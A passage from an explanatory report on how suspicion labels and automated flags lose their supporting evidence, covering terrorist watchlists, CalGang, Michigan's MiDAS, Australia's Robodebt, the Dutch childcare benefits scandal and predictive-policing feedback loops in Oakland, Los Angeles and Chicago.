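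The government changed the category openly, so this isn't definition drift. But offices can pass the total along without mentioning the change, and someone who sees only the annual figures could easily conclude that terrorists were arriving in unprecedented numbers. Verza reports that Guatemala and Argentina took similar steps against some groups, and that the United States used the policy as a pretext for attacks on alleged drug boats, killing more than 200 people.

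### California's gang database

Once gang membership can get someone classed as a terrorist, it matters a lot how officials decide who is a member. California police have long used a shared database called CalGang to identify gang members. Officers generally entered a person who met at least two criteria from a list, such as associating with known gang members, wearing gang clothing or admitting membership. The officers' original reports stayed with the agency that made the entry.

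In 2016 the California State Auditor compared entries in CalGang, a shared gang database, with the reports they were based on. Outsiders can't check the terrorist watchlist this way. Of 100 people whose entries the auditor examined at four agencies, 13 should not have been in the database because the agencies lacked adequate support for including them. The agencies could not support 131 of the 563 criteria (23%) they had recorded for these people. The database also contained 42 people whose recorded dates of birth made them less than a year old when officers entered them, and 28 of those entries said the person had admitted to being a gang member.

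Those were presumably typing errors, but they show that nobody had compared two fields on the same screen. The system was supposed to delete people's records after five years without a new entry, yet more than 600 people had deletion dates beyond that limit. Three agencies told the auditor that they had used CalGang to screen people for jobs or military service, although it was meant to help with investigations. An employer who learned that an applicant was in the database could not have discovered that the evidence for one of the criteria was missing.

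The auditor's sample was small and came from four agencies, so 13% isn't a reliable estimate for the state. The sample does show that entries could lose their connection to the evidence even when the police station that made them was supposed to have that evidence in a filing cabinet.

### Shared fingerprints of terrorist content

Online platforms pass labels to each other in a more automated way. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes, which are short digital fingerprints calculated from terrorist images and videos. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, now runs it. When somebody uploads a video, a platform can calculate its hash and look for a match in the database.

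A company that receives a hash can't reconstruct the original video or see the discussion that led another company to label it. But unlike a border officer who sees a name on a watchlist, it has the relevant evidence as soon as there is a match, because one of its own users has uploaded a copy. A moderator can watch the video and see whether it comes from a recruiter, a news programme or an archive of war crimes. Each company applies its own rules and can leave the video up. The evidence goes unused only if a company removes every match automatically.

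### Where automated scoring enters

A label can lose its evidence and uncertainty whenever one office passes it to another in a short form, even when no machine learning is involved. People nominate names for the watchlist, police officers make the entries in CalGang, and no algorithm decided that Scherfen's car was suspicious.

Automation matters most when an agency compares a person with the list. The 2013 guidance acknowledges the "inherent limitations" of a system based mainly on names, and people whose details resemble those of someone on the list can face the same searches as that person. Face matching adds another score and threshold, so the single alert an officer sees can depend on both an uncertain match and an uncertain suspicion. If the match has a 90% chance of being right and the suspicion has a 20% chance, the chance that the person is involved in terrorism is about 18%, assuming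 that a mismatched person is almost certainly innocent.

Models can also flag people for attention, as the Border Patrol's system does for unusual journeys. An agency could go further and train a model on watchlist records, with "on the list" as the label. The model would learn whom officials tend to nominate, including anyone like Scherfen, and it would not have access to the tip about the car.

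## Fraud flags that stand unless the person disproves them

Agencies in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands treated people as fraudsters or debtors unless they could prove otherwise, and pursued hundreds of thousands of them for money. Benefit agencies usually write to the people they suspect and invite them to reply, whereas people on a terrorist watchlist rarely learn what they would have to disprove.

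### How a mismatch becomes a recorded fraud

Typically, a computer compares two records, such as the earnings a claimant reported and the wages her employer reported, and flags a mismatch. The agency then sends her a notice asking for an explanation. If she doesn't reply, or her reply doesn't satisfy the agency, it records a fraud or a debt. That record enters the agency's statistics alongside cases that investigators have proved.

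A fraud flag that stands unless the person disproves it reverses the usual burden of proof, which falls on the accuser. Intent is the element of the written definition that is most often left out. In Michigan, a finding of fraud requires that the claimant intentionally caused an overpayment, according to Justia's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*. A mismatch may be good evidence of an overpayment, but it doesn't show whether somebody lied, misread a form or typed the wrong number.

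A claimant's failure to reply to a letter doesn't show whether she committed fraud. She may not have answered because she is guilty, has moved house or stopped claiming a year ago. If honest and dishonest people fail to reply equally often, recording fraud only against those who don't reply will be no more accurate than recording it against everyone with a flag.

There is a reasonable case for asking the claimant first, because she knows when she worked and an agency with thousands of mismatches can't investigate them all from scratch. These reasons might justify estimating an overpayment if she refuses to answer, but they don't justify concluding that she lied.

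### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. MiDAS followed "logic trees", fixed chains of if-then rules that the agency had written. *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, calls the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

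When an employer's records conflicted with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. She had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper. If she missed the deadline, the rules treated her as having knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if she also said she hadn't given false information on purpose. MiDAS wasn't programmed to judge intent. The agency demanded the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If she didn't appeal within 30 days, the agency could seize her tax refunds and part of her wages.

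The mismatch could also come from the calculation itself. According to another opinion from the District Court, the system spread a person's income for a quarter evenly over every week. Suppose someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The system would attribute about $460 a week to her while she was out of work, so her truthful report of no income would look false.

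CSG, a consulting company, had recommended averaging for cases where the employer didn't respond and the claimant had no credible earnings information. It also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it too punitive. But CSG wanted a clearer questionnaire and an examiner to review the system's decisions. The agency's new form offered answers that a computer could easily process, and no longer warned claimants that failing to reply would lead to a finding of fraud.

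Patti Jo Cahoo collected benefits in the first half of 2013. In May 2014 the system posted a questionnaire to her online account, and she didn't respond. A year later the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded $7,095 plus a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting the agency's emails and neglecting letters in her account because she no longer wanted benefits. That was careless, but it is hardly evidence that she lied in 2013.

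Kristen Mendyk's questionnaire went to an address where she no longer lived. She acknowledged misreporting her wages but maintained that it was a mistake. The state took $5,983.71 from her pay and tax refunds. During her bankruptcy in 2017, she signed a judgment in which she admitted fraud and agreed to pay $6,793.70, and that admission is now in her file.

The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff told the director that the system was finding fraud too often. According to the District Court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, an agency lawyer testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that his advice went "unheeded". In November 2015 the US Department of Labor found that the policy broke federal regulations. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that a first review of some of the computer's decisions then found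 93% of those reviewed to be wrong. Congressman Sander Levin called for a review of all the computer's decisions.

The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of the full review, which covered findings that nobody had appealed.

| How the agency had made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
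|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the agency reversed about 70% of the findings. It said that in most of these cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. The flag had often marked a real overpayment, but the agency had wrongly recorded that the person intended fraud.

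Staff did better than the computer, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Staff could also use the same logic trees, which required a finding of fraud if the claimant hadn't answered. Averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals among the staff-involved cases reviewed by May 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

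In the averaging cases, the agency reversed the finding unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and employers often didn't, so some claimants whose findings were reversed may have lied. The review put the burden of proof back on the agency, so its figures count the findings the agency could not support. That number is larger, by an unknown amount, than the number of honest people the agency accused.

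The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million, and Michigan passed a law against fraud findings based solely on mismatches a computer identified. The Court of Claims gave final approval to a separate $20 million settlement in January 2024 (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). Just over 3,000 people shared it, according to their lawyers (Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers, *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*), although the agency had first estimated that the system affected more than 40,000. Legal News attributed the gap partly to a state Supreme Court ruling that limited the case to people from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015.

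In 2023, however, a federal appeals court ruled for two of the agency's supervisors (FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). The four remaining plaintiffs had been sent questionnaires and notices, had 30 days to protest, and could have gone through several levels of appeal before they lost any money. The court held that no earlier case clearly prohibited this procedure, but it did not decide whether the forms themselves violated the Constitution.

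### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt worked in much the same way, though it recorded debts rather than frauds. Australia's welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, explains that the government took the income an employer had reported to the tax office, averaged it into fortnightly amounts and compared these with what the person had declared. If she couldn't satisfactorily explain the difference, the government assumed that it had overpaid her and that she was at fault, and it added a 10% fee.

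Suppose a casual worker earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights, but averaging her income over the year makes it seem that she earned A$500 in each of them. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar above A$100, the government would calculate that it had overpaid her A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total. It would then add a fee of A$260 and bill her A$2,860.

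Anyone with irregular work could have this problem. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who reported to the official inquiry points out that students were particularly likely to have it, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

Before Robodebt, the government also matched tax and welfare data, but an officer reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, often asking the person and her employer for more information. From 2015, the same kind of mismatch could establish a debt unless the person disproved it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that people had to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, although the government had the power to demand those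 documents itself.

The scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for an inquiry. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million.

Government lawyers advised in December 2014, before the Robodebt scheme began, that income averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), but the government continued to raise debts solely from averages until November 2019. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year, and it ended in 2020.

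In June 2026 a judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, on top of an earlier A$112 million settlement. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Payments are due before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, and parliament passed a bill in September to protect the payments from tax and income tests.

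### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

About 583,000 households receive childcare benefit, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch privacy regulator. The Dutch tax authority used human investigators and a learned model, which scored applications "according to the risk of inaccuracy", in the words of Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). An inaccurate application isn't necessarily dishonest, so intent was missing from the model's target before any official saw a score.

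According to a blog post republished by the AI Incident Database, the model was only a first filter. The post says officials then examined the claims with the highest scores and hastily marked some as fraudulent.

Nationality influenced who was examined. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) says that the system, introduced in 2013, treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The tax authority should have deleted its records of people's second nationalities in 2014, but it still held them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The privacy regulator called this processing unlawful and discriminatory.

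In 2020 journalists revealed that the authority had also kept secret blacklists for two decades. A news article in the AI Incident Database reports that these included unsubstantiated signs of fraud as well as credible ones, and that being on a list raised a parent's risk score. People couldn't find out why they were listed or defend themselves. As with the terrorist watchlist, an unsupported suspicion recorded in one system could count as evidence in another.

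Tens of thousands of parents faced false accusations of fraud and orders to repay thousands of euros, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The sums were large partly because officials and judges interpreted the law to mean that a parent who couldn't account for a small part of her childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit. This continued until the highest Dutch administrative court changed its position in 2019.

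The privacy regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), but none of that money went to the parents. The government separately promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. Redress has been slow, and BTW Media cautions that official claims of progress don't prove that every affected family has received it in full. The use of such models is still disputed. In May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported.

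### Software, law and policy

Better software would not have prevented most of the harm in Michigan or Australia. MiDAS applied the agency's rules, and a flawless program following them would still have recorded a failure to respond as intentional fraud. The agency's former director testified that, apart from a few hiccups, "it did what we thought it was to do". The Australian government chose to use averages despite legal advice. Clerks could have made the same mistakes by hand, but doing so for 433,000 people would have taken an enormous number of clerks, some of whom would probably have objected.

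In the Netherlands, the model contributed to discrimination by exposing some families to more scrutiny than others. It didn't set the size of the repayments or require officials to treat paperwork errors as fraud. Without the model, officials might have investigated different families just as harshly. According to BTW Media's summary, the 2024 parliamentary inquiry blamed political pressure for enforcement, inflexible laws, officials who treated signals as suspicion, and courts that upheld the results.

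Fixed rules and learned models also need different kinds of checks. A lawyer can compare the rule "no reply means intentional fraud" with the statute and see the conflict without any data. The rule is wrong in the same way every time, so a single binding judgment could settle thousands of cases. A learned model has no written rule to check against the law, so someone has to compare its scores across many families, and even then it may be unclear why a particular family scored high. But a learned model does less damage if it only chooses which files to review and the reviewers are free to find nothing wrong.

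### Reasons for automating and evidence of real fraud

The agencies did have problems to solve. MiDAS replaced a 30-year-old mainframe, partly to improve customer service and make data more accurate, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). Two years before MiDAS launched, Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011) reported state auditors' estimate that mistakes and missed fraud at the agency had cost $260 million. Robodebt began under a government that had made controlling the budget and reducing debt a priority.

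Michigan later had much larger losses. The agency paid up to $8.5 billion on fraudulent claims during the pandemic, according to the Detroit Free Press article *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency paid up to $8.5B to fraudulent claims*. The Washington Times (2023) reported that an audit found more than $3.3 billion had gone to people with no record of work or wages in the state. Officials had turned off anti-fraud checks to speed up payments, and the director at the time urged staff "not to find fraud against claimants".

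This was the opposite of MiDAS's mistake, and it was expensive. It is a reason to check claims before paying them, but not to treat people who don't respond as guilty. An agency can look up whether an applicant has ever worked in Michigan, but it could not look up what Cahoo intended in 2013.

Estimates of fraud also depend on what people count. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan doled out $3.9 billion improper unemployment payments, audit says* uses the word "improper", which includes money paid to ineligible people who didn't lie. By the end of 2023, prosecutors had charged 162 people and won 90 convictions, and the state had recovered more than $90 million, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* (2023). The convictions are the best proof of intent, but they must represent only a small fraction of the actual fraud.

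The Royal Commission, Australia's official inquiry into Robodebt, heard that welfare fraud was "miniscule", according to the part of its report reprinted by North Coast Voices. Overpayments could still have been common, since people can be overpaid by accident.

### What appeals reveal about errors

Michigan's review is an unusually good test of whether a low number of appeals means an agency's decisions are right, because the agency went back to the people who hadn't appealed.

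Appeals had resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, and nobody appealed another 62,784, an appeal rate of about 7%. State auditors found that fraud findings survived only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). If that share applied to all 4,955 cases, about 4,600 findings failed on appeal. Treating all the other findings as correct would give an error rate of about 7%. The later review reversed about 44,000 more, which brings the rate to roughly 72%.

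Many people didn't learn of the accusation until the deadline to appeal had passed. Those who did get the notices received two documents with the same title and form number but different contents, and neither mentioned that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. People who appealed also had to wait. The backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

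An agency can make appealing less worthwhile by collecting the money while the appeal is pending. In a later Michigan case over pandemic benefits, a judge's rulings in 2022 led the agency to pause collection from people who had appealed on time. *Mich. Judge Gives Final OK To $55M Pandemic Aid Deal* (Ferguson, 2025) reported that the case ended in a $55 million settlement.

The success rate of appeals isn't a reliable estimate of the error rate either. People with strong evidence are probably more likely to appeal, so their results can make an agency look worse than it is. Michigan's agency also pointed out that claimants often bring new facts to a hearing. That is a fair explanation for a reversal when the claimant had withheld a document, but it is less convincing when the agency had decided the case from an average and an unanswered form. An agency can learn about the people who don't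 appeal only by checking a sample of their cases.

Even a few appeals can expose a faulty rule, though, if somebody reads the reasons for the decisions. Between 2016 and 2022, Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal made 431 decisions questioning the use of averages to prove a debt, and about 114 accepting it. In March 2017 one member, Terry Carney, ruled that an average couldn't legally establish a debt. His argument applied to every debt calculated the same way, regardless of how many people had complained.

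The government neither appealed Carney's decision nor told the tribunal about it in later cases. It continued to use averages on the grounds that some tribunal members accepted them. The tribunal's first-level decisions weren't published, so others with Robodebt notices couldn't cite them. Kyrou quotes internal advice from May 2018 against challenging one decision, because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, the Federal Court later said the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or by taking the question to a court.

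The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing first-level tribunal decisions that raise significant questions of law or policy. Legislation for a replacement tribunal included that requirement and a duty to report systemic problems to ministers. Kyrou thinks that under these rules the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017, but concedes that the government could still have avoided a ruling by offering to settle.

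## Predictive policing and the checking of flagged places only

Michigan's agency could eventually reopen the fraud findings that nobody had appealed, but a police department can't go back and patrol the streets it skipped last year, so it may never learn what it missed. This is a particular problem for predictive policing, which uses statistical methods to choose places or people for police attention, because the crimes officers record can become the data for the next prediction.

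### Outcomes known only where someone looked

Lenders have selective labels because they never find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gives the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would come back for a hearing only if the judge releases him. Judges don't release people at random, and they may notice things in the courtroom that aren't in the file. A model trained on released defendants can therefore be wrong about the jailed ones, even if their files look the same. Testing a replacement for the judge is also difficult. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the test data come from the decisions the new system is supposed to improve.

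An analyst can see which outcomes are missing from bail data, but a street that nobody patrolled usually appears in police data as a street with little crime.

Arrest counts depend on how many offences people commit and on how many officers are there to notice. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 drug offences a year, and each patrol car leads to five arrests a year. If the police send nine cars to the first neighbourhood and one to the second, they will make 45 arrests in the first and five in the second. A map of arrests would show nine times as much drug crime in the first neighbourhood, although both have the same amount.

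The problem is smaller for crimes such as burglary, which victims often report whether or not a patrol is nearby. Researchers call these "reported" crimes and those that officers find themselves "discovered" crimes.

### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) presents a model of this process that is simple enough to solve exactly. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B, in proportion to the crime recorded in each so far. Each day has three steps.

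1. Draw a ball at random. If it is red, the officer patrols A, and if it is black, B.
2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

The model's assumptions favour the police, since the officer has no prejudices and discovers crime in each place at its true rate. The only flaw is that crimes in the neighbourhood the officer does not visit that day are not added to the urn.

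Suppose crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the officer's first discovery is in A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and the chance of patrolling A the next day rises from a half to two thirds. The split of patrols eventually settles, and every split is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one neighbourhood will end up with more than 90% of the patrols.

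Starting with more balls makes the result less random but no more accurate. If old records put 30 balls in the urn for A and 10 for B, A's long-run share of patrols will average 75%, even though A has no more crime than B. The long-run share follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls, and the true crime rate doesn't appear in it.

Suppose the officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance in B. Patrols in proportion to crime would give B 52.4% of the visits. If the officer starts by dividing visits equally, B supplies 52.4% of the new balls. But once B makes up 52.4% of the urn, it gets that share of the visits and supplies 54.8% of the new balls. B's share of the new balls is always larger than its share of the urn, so its share of the urn keeps growing, and Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets practically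 all the patrols.

This process can take a very long time, however. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, and we ignore chance, B won't reach 90% until the police have recorded about 350 billion crimes. The proof shows where the process eventually leads, but it isn't a forecast for any real police department with such similar neighbourhoods.

Patrols concentrate much faster when crime rates differ more. They also concentrate faster when old records expire, because an urn with fewer balls changes more with each new one. PredPol, a commercial system that Ensign and colleagues also studied, uses only a limited period of past data, which they imitated by giving every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They then ran the simulation with estimates of drug use in the two parts of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug incidents. If patrols had matched estimated drug use,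 the area with more use would have received 56.7% of them. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share approached 100%.

### Correcting for where the patrols went

If an officer spends 90% of days in neighbourhood A and the rest in neighbourhood B, about 90% of the crimes the officer discovers will be in A, even if both neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B.

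Suppose the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on any visit to either place. Over 1,000 days, 900 visits to A produce about 90 records and 100 visits to B produce about 10. Discarding 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves nine from each, matching the equal crime rates. The equivalent in the urn is to draw a second ball after each discovery and add a new one only if the two drawn balls differ in colour.

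The method is closely related to the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a standard technique in survey statistics that gives more weight to people who had a smaller chance of being sampled. In simulations, the method brought both the urn and PredPol's algorithm close to the right division of patrols, although PredPol's predictions remained noisy. A police department could apply it without access to the vendor's code, because it only filters the data that go into the software.

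The correction also discards most of the data, keeping only 18 of the 100 records in the example. A bigger problem is that it works only if every area has some chance of being patrolled. If the police send everyone to the highest-ranked places, no weighting can recover crimes on streets that officers had no chance of visiting. The department would have to patrol some low-ranked places at random, much as a lender could approve a few applicants it would normally reject.

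### Crimes that the public reports

Calls from the public add balls to the urn for both neighbourhoods, wherever the officer is that day. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for the long-run result when the data combine reported and discovered crimes. The table gives the results for neighbourhoods A and B, which have crime rates of 10% and 11%. In proportion to its crime rate, B should get 52.4% of patrols.

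| Weight given to public reports | B's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| One tenth | 62.4% |
| One half | 53.6% |
| All | 52.4% |

Adding crimes reported by the public greatly weakens the feedback loop, but removes it only if the police ignore the crimes they discover themselves. The error grows as the difference in crime rates between areas increases. If the rate is 10% in area A and 30% in area B, and reported and discovered crimes are weighted equally, B gets 82% of patrols when it should get 75%.

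These calculations assume that people everywhere report crime equally readily. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Akpinar and co-authors that dropped this assumption. Their simulation of Bogotá used victims' reports and no arrests, and the models predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom called the police. A department that relies on burglary reports therefore has much less reason to worry about runaway feedback than one that relies on drug arrests, but its map can still miss hotspots where victims seldom report crime.

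### Simulations of Oakland and Baltimore

In *To predict and serve?*, the best-known demonstration with real police records, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared drug crimes recorded by the police in Oakland with estimates, from census data and a national health survey, of how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. But police had made about 200 times more drug arrests in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than in areas outside them.

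Lum and Isaac then gave the police records to PredPol's published algorithm, which adapts a model of earthquakes and their aftershocks. It predicts the crime rate in an area at time *t* as

*μ* + Σ *θω* exp(−*ω*(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

where *μ* is the area's background rate and the *t*ᵢ are the times of past recorded crimes. Each recorded crime raises the prediction by an amount that depends on *θ* and *ω*, and *ω* also sets how quickly the increase fades. Race and income don't appear in the formula, but the times of past crimes come from police records, so they depend on where officers were.

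The researchers recorded which areas the algorithm would have selected on each day of 2011. It would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. In a second run, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those simulated crimes to the data. The algorithm then predicted a growing gap in crime between the selected areas and the rest of the city.

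This was a simulation and, as The Markup (2021) points out, it involved no predictions that police had used. The first run shows that the algorithm would have reproduced an existing pattern in the records. The growing gap in the second run depends on the assumed 20%, and nobody had measured how much extra crime Oakland's officers would have found.

A PredPol representative objected, in Mic's article *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that the company doesn't predict drug crime because neighbourhoods and officers can differ in how they enforce drug laws. The company thus agreed that such data can be misleading but denied that the problem affected its product. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the study had used drug crime because health surveys offer an independent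 comparison, and that any unevenly recorded crime would cause similar trouble.

Critics also pointed out that people don't always use drugs at home. Lum answered that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, and that the feedback would occur even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. Lum is right about the feedback in the second run, but the claim that the original police records misrepresented drug use in Oakland depends on those estimates.

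Feedback can also arise with ordinary hot-spot maps, which show where recorded crimes have clustered. Semsar and colleagues compared these maps with PredPol's algorithm by simulating 300 days of policing in Baltimore, and patrols became more concentrated under both. PredPol's algorithm detected the largest share of crime in seven of eight scenarios, and in five of them it divided patrols most evenly between Black and White neighbourhoods. But its bias grew faster, so it could do worse over a longer period.

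In some of the Baltimore scenarios, the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, so the bias doesn't always run in the same direction as in Oakland. But the simulation treated Baltimore's recorded crimes as all the crime there was, so it could show how patrols would diverge from the records but not whether the records were already biased.

### The Los Angeles field trial

Between November 2011 and January 2013, three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department tested predictive policing. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, and patrolled them when they had time. An algorithm had chosen the boxes on some days and a police analyst on others. The department decided at random which map to use and didn't tell the officers.

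In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler found that the proportions of Black, Latino and White people among those police arrested did not differ significantly between days with the algorithm and days without it, either across whole divisions or inside the flagged boxes. Total arrests in each division were also about the same, or slightly lower, on days with the algorithm.

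Inside the boxes, however, police made about twice as many arrests when the algorithm chose the locations. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm's better predictions, since its boxes also had more reported crime. The table shows arrests as a percentage of reported crimes in the boxes.

| Division | Analyst's boxes | Algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 7.0% | 5.6% |
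| Southwest | 10.3% | 10.7% |

Only the difference in Foothill was statistically significant, and there the algorithm's boxes had fewer arrests per crime.

The study is good evidence that the algorithm didn't change the ethnic mix of arrests compared with the analysts' choices. It doesn't show that either method was fair, because both could have sent too many officers to the same communities. It also left out stops and searches, which are much more common than arrests. By the researchers' figures, fewer than 2% of the department's contacts with the public end in an arrest.

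The trial is weaker evidence about feedback. The algorithm predicted burglary, car theft and theft from cars from crimes reported to the police, not from arrests, so the extra arrests in its boxes didn't directly raise the next day's predictions. If the input had been drug arrests, doubling them would have directly raised the predictions. Brantingham and colleagues write that pessimism may be warranted for systems that use arrests or focus on crimes where officers have more discretion. Because the trial switched randomly between the two methods, both also drew on the same growing set of records, so it couldn't show how several years of following the algorithm alone would change those records.

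Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol and disclosed this in the paper. The random assignment made it harder for their interests to affect the results, but none of the studies described here is a comparable trial run by people without a stake in the company.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In late 2013, a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man on Chicago's South Side, and warned him not to commit any more crimes. According to Lum and Isaac, McDaniel had no violent criminal record and no recent contact with the police. He was on the Strategic Subject List, a list of people a model had identified as likely to be involved in violence.

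The model's first version estimated a person's risk of being killed. It counted how many people arrested with that person later became homicide victims, and how many other victims were linked to that person through one shared acquaintance in the arrest records. The department reviewed the highest scores and put 426 people on the list in March 2013. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, note that a person at "very high risk" of homicide might have a 1% chance of being killed in a year, so a high score didn't mean that someone would probably be shot, let alone shoot anyone.

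Saunders and colleagues evaluated the list for RAND, a research organisation. Chicago wouldn't put people on the list at random, so they built a comparison group from 17,754 others who had at least one link to a homicide victim. They gave more weight to those who most resembled the people on the list in age, arrests and other respects. The group's average risk score was still lower, 209 against 269, and they adjusted for this statistically.

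Being on the list didn't change a person's chance of being the victim of a shooting or homicide, but it did increase the chance that police would arrest them for a shooting. The city had about four fewer homicides a month after the list began, but the decline had started earlier and the list didn't speed it up.

The result on victims is unsurprising, because most police districts did little to protect anyone. Headquarters gave commanders no specific instructions, and nobody mentioned the list in 69% of the management presentations that the researchers observed. Many officers simply tried to make contact with people on it. According to a passage quoted by Statewatch (2016), the increase in arrests occurred "regardless of the increased contact", so the contact doesn't seem to explain it.

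Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers used the list to find leads when investigating shootings. That could have helped them catch the right people, or led them to overlook suspects who weren't on it. Either way, the arrests would make the list look more accurate. Those arrests could also affect later scores, because later versions of the model counted earlier arrests for violence and illegal weapons. Such feedback is plausible, but the evaluation didn't test whether it raised anyone's score.

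The Chicago police were already using the fifth version of the model when RAND published its evaluation of the first. They told the BBC that the model's predictions had improved since the pilot (*Gun crime tech 'failed to save lives' in Chicago*). But neither RAND nor the department had evaluated versions two to five, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020).

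The model, which was meant to predict who would be involved in a shooting, had scored 399,412 people by July 2018. It scored everyone police had arrested at least once in the previous four years, including people with no history of violence. It left out anyone who had been shot but never arrested, because victims had no identification number in the system.

One commander told the Inspector General's office that about 95% of people with scores were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said that all of them were. In the department's data, the figure was 16.3%. For at least these two officers, a score meant to estimate the risk of a shooting had become a sign of gang membership. The Inspector General found that the department had failed to keep its training up to date, and two commanders didn't know of any formal training.

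Every sworn officer could look up the scores, and from March 2015 the police put them in arrest reports. Senior staff told the Chicago Office of Inspector General that no outside agency had access, but the sheriff's office, the mayor's office and prosecutors had received scores. Outside agencies said they had received no guidelines for using the scores. As with the terrorist watchlist, the label reached people who had no explanation of what it meant.

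Evidence of innocence had little effect on a score. The model counted arrests even when prosecutors dropped the charges or a court acquitted the person. The department also didn't update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. A high score could lead to a warning visit like McDaniel's, and people who had received a warning could face harsher charges if police arrested them again. The department shut the programme down in November 2019.

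### Evidence from police departments and the position in 2026

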